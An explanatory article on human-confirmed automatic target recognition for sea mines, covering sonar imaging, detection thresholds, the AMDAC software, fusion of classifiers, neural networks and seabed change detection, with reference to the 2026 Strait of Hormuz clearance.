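# Human-confirmed automated detection of sea mines by naval systems

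## Sea mines, the steps of minehunting and the two kinds of error

A sea mine is a self-contained explosive device placed in the water to explode when a ship or submarine comes near. Navies lay mines to close an area to an enemy or to push enemy traffic into a particular channel, according to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Mines* (2025). Ships, helicopters, divers and, increasingly, uncrewed vehicles search suspect waters for mines with sonar and use cameras or lasers at close range.

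Most of what these sensors detect is not a mine. Rocks, oil drums, lost fishing gear and fish can all return mine-like echoes, and minehunters call these objects clutter. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software marks objects in the sensor data that might be mines. A trained operator then accepts or rejects each mark before anyone acts on it. Whoever sets up the system must choose how readily the software marks objects. If it marks them more readily, it misses fewer mines but produces more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on how the operator handles the extra marks.

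### Mines, sweeping and hunting

The US Navy's 1996 manual *Mine Warfare* describes three groups of mines, classified by their position in the water. A bottom mine rests on the seabed under its own weight, sometimes partly or wholly buried in mud. Because it does not have to float, it can hold a large charge, but it works best against surface ships in water less than about 200 feet (60 metres) deep. A moored mine has a buoyant case held at a set depth by a cable attached to an anchor. It suits deeper water and carries a smaller charge. A drifting mine has no anchor and moves with the wind and current. It endangers friendly and neutral ships as much as the enemy's, so drifting mines usually contain a device that sinks them after a short time.

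Iran's mines have been a practical worry for shipping in the Strait of Hormuz since early 2026. According to *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026), the moored Maham-3 is 0.8 metres across, holds 120 kilograms of explosive and works in water up to 100 metres deep. The Maham-2 sits on the bottom with a 320-kilogram charge, and Sutton rates it as much harder to detect than the moored types. It is also an influence mine, which fires without contact when its sensors pick up a ship's noise or magnetic field. Its owner can set it to stay dormant for several days and then to ignore a chosen number of passing ships.

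Those settings affect the choice between the two ways of clearing mines. In minesweeping, a ship or helicopter tows gear through the water, either cables that cut the moorings or devices that imitate a ship to make influence mines fire. This clears a whole strip of sea without locating individual mines, but a mine set to let six ships pass before it can fire will also stay inactive through the first six sweeps. Minehunting means locating each mine individually and then avoiding, removing or destroying it. The firing mechanism makes no difference here, because the hunter is looking for the object itself. According to the American joint doctrine in *JP 3-15* (2016), hunting puts the clearing force at less risk than sweeping, covers an area more thoroughly and is more likely to find a mine.

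Minehunting works only as well as the hunter can tell a mine from everything else underwater. Burial, an echo-absorbing case or a cluttered seabed can each make it fail. The 1996 manual's general rule is therefore to hunt where conditions allow and sweep elsewhere.

### One contact from first echo to explosion

The AN/SQQ-32, a sonar that entered US Navy service in 1990, shows how people did this work before software took over much of the searching. The ship lowers a body on a cable. The body holds two sonars, one with long range and coarse resolution and the other with shorter range and much finer resolution. FAS's *AN/SQQ-32* (1998), a reference page of the Federation of American Scientists, describes a separate display for each sonar and two operators at independent consoles. Even then, the system had a computer aid for detection in heavily cluttered water.

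Suppose the ship passes a metal cylinder lying on sand.

The detection operator sees an echo on the long-range display and decides that it deserves a closer look. At this point it is only a contact, meaning anything that a sensor or a person has marked for attention. The detection operator passes the position to the classification operator, who decides whether the contact is mine-like. To do this, the classification operator examines it with the fine sonar, estimates its size and shape, looks for the ringing pattern that metal gives off, and may have the ship move round to see it from another side. Under the manual, a contact that the operator cannot confidently call harmless must stay classed as mine-like until somebody identifies it. The doctrine therefore already leaned toward false alarms at this step years before anyone had to choose a setting for ATR software.

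Examining a doubtful contact can delay the search for others. In the earlier AN/SQQ-30, the two sonar heads could not turn independently, so while one operator was classifying a contact, the other could search only the same sector. Every rock that needed a second look held up the search elsewhere. The AN/SQQ-32 steers its heads separately, which removes this delay, but the classification operator still has to examine the rock.

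Next the crew determines the cylinder's position to a thousandth of a minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly two metres. *Mine Warfare* treats this localisation as a separate step because another unit may have to find the same object days later, which is called reacquisition.

To identify an object, a diver or a remotely operated vehicle with a video camera and sonar goes to it, and the diver or the person watching the video decides whether it is a mine and, if so, what type. According to the manual, this keeps the force from using explosive charges on junk and from believing in a minefield that does not exist.

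Neutralisation is the last step. The ship that found the mine may destroy it at once, which American crews call "blow as you go", or one unit may find the mine and another identify and destroy it. The mine countermeasures commander, who controls the ships, helicopters and divers, plans how to divide the work. Crews cannot confirm from the surface or by sonar that the charge worked, even if it exploded, so a diver or vehicle should go back and check. If time is short, the check can wait until the force has met its objective.

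Engineers do not always divide the steps of minehunting as navies do. In naval usage, classification means deciding only whether an object is "mine-like". *Towards Robust ATR in Sonar Imagery*, a set of lecture slides (Petillot, 2014), uses "classification" for deciding whether the object is a mine and "identification" for deciding which type. A success rate quoted for software that "classifies mines" may therefore refer to either meaning of classification.

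### How sonar makes a picture of the seabed

A side-scan sonar sends out a short pulse of sound to each side of a moving vehicle, in a beam that is wide across the direction of travel but very narrow along it. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after a tenth of a second comes from something 75 metres away. The sonar records the strength of the echoes over time, and each pulse produces one thin line of an image, bright where the echo was strong. As the vehicle moves, these lines build up an image of the seabed. The US Navy's AN/AQS-14, a side-scan sonar towed behind a helicopter, showed this image to an operator on board as a scrolling display and recorded it on tape for analysis after the mission.

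The method loses detail with range because the beam spreads. A beam half a degree wide covers about 0.9 metres of seabed at 100 metres and about 1.7 metres at 200. At the longer range, a mine less than a metre across appears as a smudge. Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this by combining the echoes from many pulses, correcting for the vehicle's exact position at each one, as if a single very long sonar had received them all. The farther away an object is, the more pulses strike it and the longer that imaginary sonar becomes, so the detail stays roughly constant with range. The correction has to be accurate to a fraction of a wavelength, and an unsteady vehicle blurs the image.

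In either kind of image, an object standing on the seabed appears as a bright patch with a dark one behind it. The bright patch comes from the object's near face, which reflects sound straight back to the sonar. The dark patch is an acoustic shadow, where the object blocks sound from reaching the seabed and almost no echo returns. The shadow's length depends partly on the object's height. An image in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1997) shows cylinders of several sizes lying at different angles, each with its shadow, and two spheres that appear only as a pair of bright dots.

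The shadow is often the better clue. Sand and gravel also scatter sound back, and on a noisy bottom this background can drown out the mine's echo, while a patch with no echo still stands out. Schuster (1997), in *Innovative trainer synthesizes mine-hunting sonar signals*, describes AN/SQQ-32 operators judging the shape and sharpness of the shadow in those conditions, and relying on the echo mainly for objects clear of the bottom, such as moored mines. He adds that a mission's success ultimately depends on the operator's skill in reading the data. His article promotes a training simulator, so he had a reason to stress skill, but the physics supports his claim, because a boulder also has a bright face and a dark shadow, a cylinder looks quite different end-on than from the side, and a mine completely buried in mud casts no shadow.

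### Threshold, misses and false alarms

ATR software typically gives each contact a score for how closely it resembles a mine, and marks the contact for the operator if the score is above a threshold. A mine that scores below the threshold is a miss, and clutter that scores above it is a false alarm.

Each kind of error has its own measure. The probability of detection is the number of mines marked divided by the number of mines present. The false alarm density is the number of non-mines marked divided by the area searched, usually in square kilometres or square nautical miles.

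Here are ten invented contacts from two square kilometres of seabed, four of them mines.

| Contact | What it is | Score | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mine | 0.95 | marked | marked |
| 2 | Mine | 0.91 | marked | marked |
| 3 | Boulder | 0.84 | marked | marked |
| 4 | Mine | 0.78 | marked | marked |
| 5 | Oil drum | 0.66 | – | marked |
| 6 | Boulder | 0.59 | – | marked |
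| 7 | Mine, half buried | 0.52 | – | marked |
| 8 | Fishing trap | 0.43 | – | – |
| 9 | Sand ripple | 0.31 | – | – |
| 10 | Shoal of fish | 0.18 | – | – |

With the threshold at 0.70, the software marks three of the four mines and one boulder. The probability of detection is 75% and the false alarm density is 0.5 per square kilometre. With the threshold lowered to 0.50, the software also marks the half-buried mine, the oil drum and another boulder. The probability of detection rises to 100%, the false alarm density triples to 1.5 per square kilometre, and the share of marks that are mines (the positive predictive value) falls from three in four to four in seven.

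Each threshold gives one point on a graph with detection on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal axis. Joining the points gives the detection curve, which engineers call a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. A better curve requires a better sensor, better software or a cleaner seabed. For example, software that gave the half-buried mine a score of 0.80 would find all four mines at the stricter threshold, still with a single false alarm.

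The operator reviews the contacts after these steps. An operator who looks only at the marked contacts can reject the boulder that scored 0.70 but cannot restore contact 7, because it was not marked. A mine that the sonar did not image has no score, so it is missed at any threshold.

In real searches, mines make up a far smaller share of contacts than four in ten. Petillot describes mine detection as a rare-event problem that still requires a very high probability of detection, and puts the useful false alarm probability at around one in a hundred million. A square kilometre imaged in ten-centimetre squares contains a hundred million squares, so if the figure applies to each square, it allows about one false alarm per square kilometre. Petillot also separates clutter that causes software errors, such as sand ripples, from clutter that resembles a mine in the sensor data, such as a field of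 rocks. Better statistical models of the seabed can help with ripples, but telling a mine from a rock that looks just like one in the image requires another view or another sensor.

### What each error costs

A missed mine can sink a ship and kill its crew. Mines are small and cheap, but one can blow open the hull of a large vessel below the waterline, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mines, Naval*.

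If the operator lets a false alarm through, a vehicle or diver has to go back, find the object again and inspect it, and the route stays closed or doubtful in the meantime. Detecting more objects also means spending more time on the earlier step of classifying them, as Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's mine warfare centre in Ostend, says in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*. An enemy can exploit this. According to the National Academies' *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000), a handful of real mines makes a highly effective minefield on a rough seabed already full of mine-like objects. False alarms also add to risk, because they use up time, and under *JP 3-15* a tighter deadline means accepting more risk.

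When US forces cleared the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, they located more than 200 mine-like objects, of which 11 were mines. These figures deserve some caution because they come from unnamed US officials via Axios, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026). If they are right, the searchers found at least 17 harmless objects for every mine. According to Stephen's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, the work took about four months, with sonar on uncrewed craft finding suspect objects and divers or robotic craft destroying the mines.

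Shipping was slow to return. The strait averaged about 138 transits a day in 2025, while US forces assisted 37 over two days in late August 2026, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Missiles and drones also kept ships away, so false alarms can explain only part of the delay. But Vianello and Giorguli argue in *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* that even a field of old mines forces a navy to formally clear the area and verify the result before traffic can safely resume, and that shipowners and insurers must believe that result.

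Inspecting a contact shows whether it is a false alarm, but no such check reveals the mines a search has missed. The International Maritime Organization said in June that about 80 mines lay in the key shipping lanes, a figure that Stephen repeats from the Financial Times. Only 11 have been found. The estimate may have been too high, or some mines may still be there. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that analysts found no clear satellite evidence for some of Iran's mining claims, and that in November naval experts still doubted its reports of ships striking mines. The probability of detection is the share of the mines present that a search finds, and in a real minefield the searchers do not know how many are present. To measure it, navies have to lay dummy mines and count how many the search finds.

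## Recognising a mine by its shape: the US Navy's side-scan sonar software and its successors

Engineers who write ATR software need to test it on images of seabed where they already know the positions of the mines. In the 1990s the US Navy's Coastal Systems Station, a laboratory in Panama City, Florida, used three collections of sonar images for this purpose, two from side-scan sonars and one from a synthetic aperture sonar. The laboratory, private companies and universities all tried their programs on them. *Automated Detection/Classification of Sea Mines in Sonar Imagery* (Dobeck, Hyland and Smedley, 1997) describes the laboratory's own program, AMDAC (Advanced Mine Detection and Classification), in enough detail to trace how it processes an image of a patch of seabed. The mines in the images were all bottom mines, which are harder to detect than moored ones, and each image came from a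 single pass of the sonar.

### Finding an echo followed by a shadow

Raw sonar images are unevenly bright because echoes weaken with distance, the sonar's amplification rarely compensates exactly, gravel reflects strongly, and mud absorbs sound. AMDAC therefore divides the brightness of each pixel by the average brightness at the same range. A pixel with a brightness of 60 where the average is 40 becomes 1.5, and so does a pixel of 15 farther out where the average is 10. The program caps the result at 4. Ordinary seabed then has a brightness of about 1, echoes lie between 1 and 4, and shadows lie between 0 and 1.

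This simple correction was enough for the Panama City images, where most of the unevenness came from range. A seabed with large patches of gravel or mud needs an average taken close to each pixel instead. In *Normalization of ambient background intensity in high-resolution sonar imagery*, Dobeck (2003) notes that the sonar's motion also causes patchy brightness, and warns that such patches are hard to tell from a real echo and shadow when the mine gives a poor image. Two years later, in *Image normalization using the serpentine forward-backward filter*, Dobeck (2005) tested two more filters for reducing the false alarms.

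Next comes the matched filter, a template that the program lays over every pixel in turn to measure how well the surroundings fit. Moving away from the sonar, the template has a strip in front of the object, a zone for the echo, a small gap that does not count, and a zone for the shadow. The published coefficients reduce to a short formula:

score = 2(E − 1) + 4(1 − S) − F

Here E is the average brightness in the echo zone, S is the average in the shadow zone, and F is the average amount by which the strip in front differs from 1, whether brighter or darker. A mine with an echo of 1.5 and a shadow of 0.75 behind an even strip of seabed scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A patch of gravel with a brightness of 2 throughout scores 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, which the program sets to zero. Subtracting F lowers the score of objects larger than a mine. A long ridge of rock might have the same echo and shadow as the mine,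 but if it also fills the strip in front and makes F equal to 1, its score drops to 1.

The program marks a detection where enough pixels inside a mine-sized window have high scores. The engineers chose the pair of thresholds, for score and pixel count, that gave the fewest false alarms at a given detection rate. They kept the test lenient, and no later stage recovers a mine that it discards. Its main purpose is to discard most of the seabed with little computation, since the program has to repeat the calculation at every pixel. Dobeck and colleagues call ten surviving detections per image a very generous number.

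Each type of mine needs a separate template for each of three range bands. For geometrical reasons, the shadow zone for one of the side-scan sonars is 5 pixels long in the nearest band and 11 pixels long in the other two.

### Working out height from a shadow

Suppose a sonar travels at height H above a flat seabed, and an object of height h stands at horizontal distance R. The lowest ray of sound that clears the top of the object reaches the seabed at a distance L behind it. The seabed in between is in shadow. The ray, the seabed and a vertical line down from the sonar form a right triangle with height H and base R + L. The ray, the seabed and the object form a smaller triangle with the same angles, height h and base L. The two triangles have the same proportions, so h/L = H/(R + L), and therefore:

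h = H·L/(R + L)

If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, the object is 40 metres away and its shadow is 2 metres long, the object's height h is 20/42, or about 0.48 metres. The same object would cast a 1-metre shadow at 20 metres and a 4-metre shadow at 80, so one template cannot work at all ranges. Blurred edges have fairly little effect on the height estimate, since an error of 10 centimetres in the shadow's length changes it by only about 2 centimetres.

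*Automatic Target Classification Using Multiple Sidescan Sonar Images of Different Orientations*, a report by Zerr, Stage and Guerrero from NATO's undersea research centre, applies this calculation separately to each sonar beam that crosses the shadow. This gives a height profile of the object, which is nearly level for a cylinder lying side-on and slopes at both ends for a truncated cone. The report favours the shadow over the echo because the shadow's outline hardly changes when the sonar's viewpoint shifts a little, while the echo combines several kinds of reflection and can change a great deal.

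The formula assumes a flat seabed, and even a gentle slope makes the calculated height wrong. If the seabed behind the same object falls away at 5 degrees, the shadow stretches to about 3.2 metres and the formula gives a height of 0.73 metres. If it rises at 5 degrees, the shadow shrinks to about 1.5 metres and the formula gives 0.35 metres. Software set to look for a mine half a metre high could reject the object in either case. Lowering the threshold to allow for slopes would also make the software accept rocks that really are 0.35 or 0.73 metres high.

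Burial shortens a mine's shadow, since only the exposed part casts one. If the example mine sinks 30 centimetres into the sand, its shadow shortens from 2 metres to about 0.7. Marine growth can thicken the mine's outline, and growth on the surrounding seabed casts shadows that merge with the mine's. Zerr and colleagues point out that ripples, pebbles and stone fields also distort the edge of the shadow.

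In the Panama City synthetic aperture images, taken in shallow water, sound scattered from the sea surface had filled in the shadows. The engineers therefore replaced the template's shadow zone with a second strip of ordinary seabed, so the filter looked only for a bright patch of the right size. They say the usual practice when a clue is missing is to loosen the detection thresholds and let the classifier reject the extra false alarms.

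### Forty-five measurements and two classifiers

For each detection, AMDAC calculates 45 features, or numbers that describe it. They include the length and width of an ellipse fitted to the echo, the echo's strength, and the shadow's length and darkness. Thirty are based on counts of pixels above a series of brightness levels. Another is the number of detections in the whole image, a rough indication of how cluttered the seabed is.

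Using all 45 features would make the program worse. With only a few dozen example mines, some combination of features will separate mines from clutter in the examples by accident, and that combination will fail on new images. The engineers wanted a small set that worked, but 45 features allow about 35 trillion combinations, too many to test. Their program picked the best single feature, then the feature that helped most alongside it, and so on, which takes at most 1,035 trials. It then tried removing features that had become useless. On one side-scan collection, this second pass cut false alarms from 0.28 to 0.12 per image, with detection unchanged at 91%.

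To decide which set was "best", the program added up missed mines and false alarms, each multiplied by a weight. The weights determined how many false alarms counted as much as one missed mine. So the engineers decided part of the trade-off between the two errors when they designed the software, before any crew could choose a threshold.

Two classifiers then process the contact, each using its own set of features. One compares the contact with the training examples closest to it and estimates what share of them were mines. The other draws a slightly curved boundary between mines and clutter and checks which side the contact falls on. AMDAC classifies a contact as mine-like only if both classifiers do. In one image, the matched filter had marked four objects. Each classifier accepted two of them, but the only one both accepted was the real mine.

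The engineers compare this to asking for a second doctor's opinion. But the program raises an alarm only when both classifiers agree, so an error by either one can make it miss a real mine. The risk is more worrying for unfamiliar mines. When a contact is unlike anything in the training set, the classifier that relies on nearby examples gives zero confidence for both "mine" and "clutter". The published rule requires confidence in "mine" to exceed confidence in "clutter" after scaling, which is impossible when both are zero. The program would therefore reject a mine of a completely new shape, even though an operator might well have wanted to look at it.

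### What AMDAC found in the test images

Hyland and Dobeck (1995), in *Sea mine detection and classification using side-looking sonar*, trained an earlier version of the software on 30 images and tested it on another 30. It correctly marked 84% of the mines, with 1.4 false alarms per image. AMDAC did considerably better. For two of the three collections, Dobeck and colleagues could also compare AMDAC with an expert sonar operator.

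| Sonar | Operator: mines found | Operator: false alarms per image | AMDAC: mines found | AMDAC: false alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-scan 1 | 80% | 0.72 | 90% | 0.42 |
| Side-scan 2 | no data | no data | 91% | 0.12 |
| Synthetic aperture, stricter setting | 68% | 0.23 | 68% | 0.21 |
| Synthetic aperture, looser setting | – | – | 92% | 0.64 |

The two synthetic aperture rows show that a looser setting cut the share of mines missed from 32% to 8% but tripled false alarms, adding 43 per hundred images. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an operator spends a minute checking each false alarm, but much less attractive if each one sends a vehicle back to the seabed.

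These figures come from small collections. The paper gives the synthetic aperture collection as 255 images in some places and 215 in another, and the stated total of 335 for all three collections fits the smaller number. The second side-scan sonar supplied 60 images, in which the program missed three mines and raised seven false alarms. Three misses at a detection rate of 91% imply about 33 mines, so one more miss would have lowered the rate by three percentage points. Seven false alarms across all 60 images match the published false alarm rate, so that rate appears to include images the engineers had used to train the program and choose its features. Results on a new stretch of seabed would probably be worse. Dobeck and colleagues advise caution in generalising, and Zerr and colleagues, writing at about the same time, judged automatic processing in general to be worse than skilled operators,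 though more predictable.

Two of the three missed mines had weak echoes and very poor shadows, and the third lay in a bright band of sound scattered from the sea surface. The seven false alarms looked very much like mines, so although an operator would receive few of them, they would be hard to reject.

False alarms per image are also hard to compare across systems, because the number depends on how much seabed each image covers.

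### Combining programs from different laboratories

The Panama City engineers expected more from combining whole programs, because several laboratories and companies had written theirs independently. Dobeck explains in *Fusing outputs from multiple detection/classification schemes*, a US Navy patent, that programs built on different mathematics tend to mark the same mines but different pieces of clutter. Keeping only the contacts on which they agree should therefore remove many false alarms and few mines.

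In an invented example, two programs each find 95% of the mines in an area and wrongly mark 20 of its 100 clutter objects. If their errors are unrelated, both programs will mark only 4 of the clutter objects but still about 90% of the mines. Each program can therefore run at a looser threshold than would be acceptable if it were used alone. The benefit shrinks if the errors are related, and some certainly are, because a rock of the same size and shape as a mine is likely to fool both programs.

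In practice, the patent's method combines the programs' scores rather than simply counting their votes. One program might score contacts from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to infinity, so the method first converts the scores to a common scale. For a score P with no upper limit, one conversion is C = P/(P + T), where T is the threshold at which that program finds a chosen share of mines, say 90%. A contact exactly at the threshold gets 0.5, whichever program scored it. The method then groups marks that are close enough together to be the same object, combines their scores with suitable weights, and compares the total with a final threshold.

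Huang, Ciany and colleagues (*Data fusion of computer-aided detection/computer-aided classification algorithms for classification of mines*, 2000) combined three programs on side-scan data from very shallow water and cut false alarms to a quarter or less of what any one program produced. Aridgides, Fernández and Dobeck (*Processing string fusion approach investigation for automated sea mine classification*, 2003) combined four programs, using a statistical rule to weigh their scores. This cut false alarms by a factor of up to eight compared with the best single program, at the same rate of correct classification. The statistical rule also did better than counting how many programs agreed.

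"Up to" eight times is a best case, and Aridgides and colleagues had tuned their own program's settings and features to the new sonar data. The method also worked outside the laboratory, in a 2002 trial sponsored by the Office of Naval Research, where programs from Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and Panama City ran together in real time on an uncrewed underwater vehicle. *Real-time performance of fusion algorithms for computer aided detection and classification* (Ciany, Zurawski and colleagues, 2003) reports that the combination reliably classified mine-like objects on the bottom with far fewer false alarms than a single program.

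### What neural networks changed

In all these programs, people decided what to measure. A modern neural network learns this from labelled examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's many internal settings until its answers match the labels, and in the process it develops its own templates for edges, echoes and shadows. (One of AMDAC's two classifiers was also called a neural network, but it used features that engineers had designed.) *Mine-JEPA* (2026), a paper on classifying mines in side-scan images, describes the field's move from hand-made features, which were often unreliable when examples were few, to networks that learn from the images. Many researchers start with a network already trained on ordinary photographs and adapt it to sonar.

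The new method needs even more examples than the old one, and images of real mines are scarce. The Panama City laboratory has tried to make up for the shortage with unlabelled images, which are plentiful. Sheffield, Bobe and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in Self-Supervised Learning for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data Processing*, took 400,000 small unlabelled images and made two altered copies of each by, for example, flipping, cropping or blurring it. They trained a network to recognise which copies came from the same original, and in doing so it learned to describe objects on the seabed without labels. A simpler classifier then learned to separate objects from clutter using between 60 and 6,000 labelled images.

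The pre-trained system achieved a higher F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of marks that are correct, than a network trained only on the labelled images. But the test set contained equal numbers of objects and clutter images, unlike a real search, so a high score is a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator would face. If a network accepts 95% of mines and 5% of clutter, 95% of its marks are mines when the two are equally common, but only about 53% are when there are 17 harmless objects for every mine, as in the figures reported from the Strait of Hormuz.

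Full synthetic aperture images were too large for the graphics processors, so Sheffield and colleagues first used an older kind of filter, a pair of simple anomaly detectors, to cut out small images that seemed to contain something. If a navy used the same arrangement at sea, the network would never receive a mine that the simple detectors had missed. Researchers are also trying larger networks, as in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026). Its references include several studies of how to choose pre-training images and how to enlarge a small set of sonar images with altered copies, which suggests that the shortage of examples is still a central concern.

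Another solution is to create artificial examples. Guerneve and Mignotte, in *Expect the Unexpected*, a 2024 paper from the Edinburgh company SeeByte, put about 100 three-dimensional computer models of objects such as mines, anchors, tyres, lobster traps and wrecks into sonar images. To place an object in a real image, their software estimates the shape of the seabed at that spot, sets the model on it and calculates which parts would reflect sound and which would lie in shadow. An additional network can then adjust the result to look like a particular sonar's output. The training set combined these images with fully simulated ones and real images of mostly empty seabed.

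They wanted a detector for man-made objects in general, and tested it on 40 real images containing various objects. It found several that were absent from its training data, including a bicycle, an aircraft and a triangular mine. When they trained the same network on mines alone, its detection rate on these objects was 30% lower on average. A specialised detector is therefore likely to do well on the types of mine it was trained on and less well on unfamiliar ones. The general detector, however, also marked angular rocks and, in one image, a dredging scar.

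Another drawback of simulated objects was that they were usually sharper and brighter than real ones, so the network gave real objects lower scores. To find most of the real objects, the user has to lower the threshold, which causes more false alarms, particularly on rocky seabeds. Guerneve and Mignotte suggest having a trained operator review the marks after the mission. SeeByte sells software of this kind, so independent tests are desirable, although Guerneve and Mignotte report the false alarms openly.

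### Why the seabed matters so much

Flat sand makes detection fairly easy because only the objects lying on it produce echoes and shadows, but sand ripples produce rows of both. Zerr and colleagues said they worked with simulated shadows because a classifier trained on real images can do very well, but only where those images were recorded. To make it work everywhere, a navy would have to record every known mine on every type of seabed and in different seasons.

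Software can take account of the seabed around each contact. *Sonar Image Interpretation for Sub-Sea Operations* (Daniell, 2015), a thesis written at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh with SeeByte, describes a system built on a Haar cascade, a standard detector that applies a series of simple light-and-dark templates and rejects most of the image early on. Separate software divided the seabed into areas by texture, and a neural network used the local texture to select which of the detector's marks to keep. With the detection rate held at 85%, this removed 70% of the false alarms.

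That is a large gain for an operator, but 85% is an average over all the seabed types in the test. If most marks on rippled sand are false, a filter can lower the total number of marks by rejecting more of them there. It may then miss more mines on rippled sand but find enough extra mines on flat sand to keep the average the same. An enemy who knew this would lay mines in the ripples. To rule out this weakness, a navy needs the detection rate for each type of seabed.

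Daniell also built a detector with templates calculated from the echo and shadow that a three-dimensional box would produce at each range and angle. On cylinders imaged by one model of sonar, it had 80% fewer false alarms than the Haar cascade, again at 85% detection. When Daniell trained it on mines imaged by another model of sonar, its detection rate was only 6% lower. Building the geometry of shadows into the software seems to have made it less dependent on examples from a particular sensor.

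Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2023), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, measure how well a detector works on the seabed the vehicle is crossing. Their program inserts simulated mines at random places in the sonar image just recorded, runs the detector and notes which ones it finds. After many repetitions, the share found at each place gives a map of the probability of detection. Processing an image built from 1,000 sonar pulses takes between half a second and a minute, which is fast enough for a computer on board the vehicle.

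In their example, the detector found fewer objects among marine growth than on flat seabed, and fewer at long range, where growth and bumps cast longer shadows that can hide an object. The operator sets a minimum acceptable detection rate, and SeeByte's mission software, Neptune, can send the vehicle back over areas that fall below it before the mission ends. The vehicle spends extra time on the difficult seabed, but the operator does not have to review the extra marks that lowering the threshold everywhere would produce on the easy parts.

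The map's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated objects are. If they are sharper than real mines, as Guerneve and Mignotte found with theirs, the detector will find them more easily and the map will be too optimistic. The map also covers only the shapes that were inserted, and the program places them on top of the seabed, so a high value is weak evidence that the detector would find a half-buried mine. The authors used their own company's detector, and the Neptune example was a simulated mission. A trial with real dummy mines on the same seabed would show how far the map can be trusted.

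### Looking again from another direction

When Guerneve and colleagues ran their method on missions with several passes, the map depended on the vehicle's direction of travel. Ripples may hide an object from one side but not from another. The team concluded that a complete map needs two passes at right angles.

The same applies to the contacts, since a cylinder that could pass for a small rock end-on shows its length from the side. In *Classification using multiple pass fusion*, Wilby and Harbaugh combine the detections from several passes, which provides features that no single pass contains. A second view can therefore both raise the detection rate and cut false alarms. It also takes more time, because covering an area again at right angles roughly doubles the distance the vehicle has to travel.

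To avoid the extra passes, Zerr and colleagues proposed a side-scan sonar that records three views at once, one straight out to the side and two at adjustable angles up to 45 degrees forward or back. They tested the idea on simulated shadows of ten shapes, some mines and others the anchors of moored mines, and recommended building such a sonar for trials.

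## Location and movement: comparing seabed surveys and tracking contacts

Some rocks look just like mines on sonar, even from two directions. An earlier survey of the same seabed can sometimes rule them out, because an object that was there before the threat arose cannot be a newly laid mine. Navies therefore survey important harbours and shipping routes in peacetime and keep the images. After a warning, they survey again and look for new objects, a method called change detection. It is most useful where clutter is dense, or where nobody knows what the mine looks like, as with a homemade bomb.

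Barrett (2008), in *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues for surveying American ports in advance. Steel drums, refrigerators and cars have collected on the bottom there over decades, and without an earlier survey a clearance team would have to inspect every one that looked like a mine. In January 1980, a claim that someone had mined the Sacramento River was enough to close it for four days while the US Navy searched. Barrett cites an estimate that a first survey of the twenty busiest US ports would take three years and cost $14 million.

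### Matching contacts by position

The older way to compare two surveys is to search each one separately and compare the lists of contacts. If a contact in the new list lies within a chosen distance of one in the old, the software treats them as the same object. *Automated change detection using Synthetic Aperture Sonar imagery* (Gendron, Lohrenz and Dubberley, 2009) describes a US Naval Research Laboratory system that also compares shadow outlines and the surrounding scene, so that the surveyor can quickly sort new objects from old.

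Position alone is a weak guide to whether two surveys have found the same object. Underwater vehicles cannot receive satellite navigation signals while submerged, so they estimate their position from their own movement, and the error grows until they surface for a fix. The same rock can therefore appear in slightly different places in two surveys, and the maximum distance allowed for a match has to account for this.

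Suppose the old survey lists 100 contacts per square kilometre and an enemy lays a mine at a random spot. With a matching distance of 5 metres, the software would dismiss the mine as a known object if it lay within a 79-square-metre circle around any old contact. These circles cover about 0.8% of the area, so the chance of missing the mine is about 0.8%. At 20 metres, each circle covers 1,257 square metres and the chance rises to about 12%.

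A short matching distance can fail to pair two surveys' records of the same object, for example when the recorded positions differ with a standard deviation of 5 metres north to south and 5 metres east to west.

| Matching distance | Old contacts wrongly reported as new, per km² | Chance of dismissing a new mine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 61 | 0.8% |
| 10 m | 14 | 3% |
| 15 m | 1 | 7% |
| 20 m | 0 | 12% |

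The matching distance acts as another threshold. With a shorter distance, the system dismisses fewer mines but sends the operator more old clutter. Better navigation reduces this trade-off. If the standard deviation fell to 2 metres, a matching distance of 5 metres would leave only about 4 old contacts to recheck, and the chance of dismissing a mine would still be 0.8%.

These figures are based on the assumption that old contacts are scattered at random. Real clutter gathers around wrecks and rocky outcrops, where the chance of dismissing a mine would be higher.

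### Subtracting the old image from the new one

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) compares the images themselves. *Automated Change Detection in Streaming SAS Imagery* (Midtgaard, 2018) describes a program that uses the vehicle's navigation to fetch the part of the old survey covering the same seabed, with a margin for error. It puts brightness on a logarithmic scale, so that echoes and shadows count about equally, and smooths out the fine grain that differs between any two sonar images.

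The program then looks for distinctive points that appear in both images. In one scene it found 1,861 points in the old image and 1,532 in the new one. It matched 246 pairs, and 187 of those fitted the same shift, rotation and stretch of the old image onto the new. After adjusting the old image, the program subtracts it from the new one pixel by pixel. A rock present in both surveys mostly cancels out, while a new object keeps its bright echo and dark shadow. An object that has gone leaves a dark patch where its echo was and a bright patch where its shadow was.

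The subtraction always leaves some differences unrelated to mines, because the vehicle does not follow exactly the same track twice, and waves, currents and animals change the scene. Marking every difference would give the operator too many to check, so the program runs a matched filter over the difference image, much as the US Navy's AMDAC does over a single image. It then combines the results from all the passes over each spot, and counts a pass that should have shown the object but did not as evidence that the object is not there.

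The method assumes that the seabed was free of mines during the first survey. A mine that was already there would appear in both surveys and be ignored along with the rocks.

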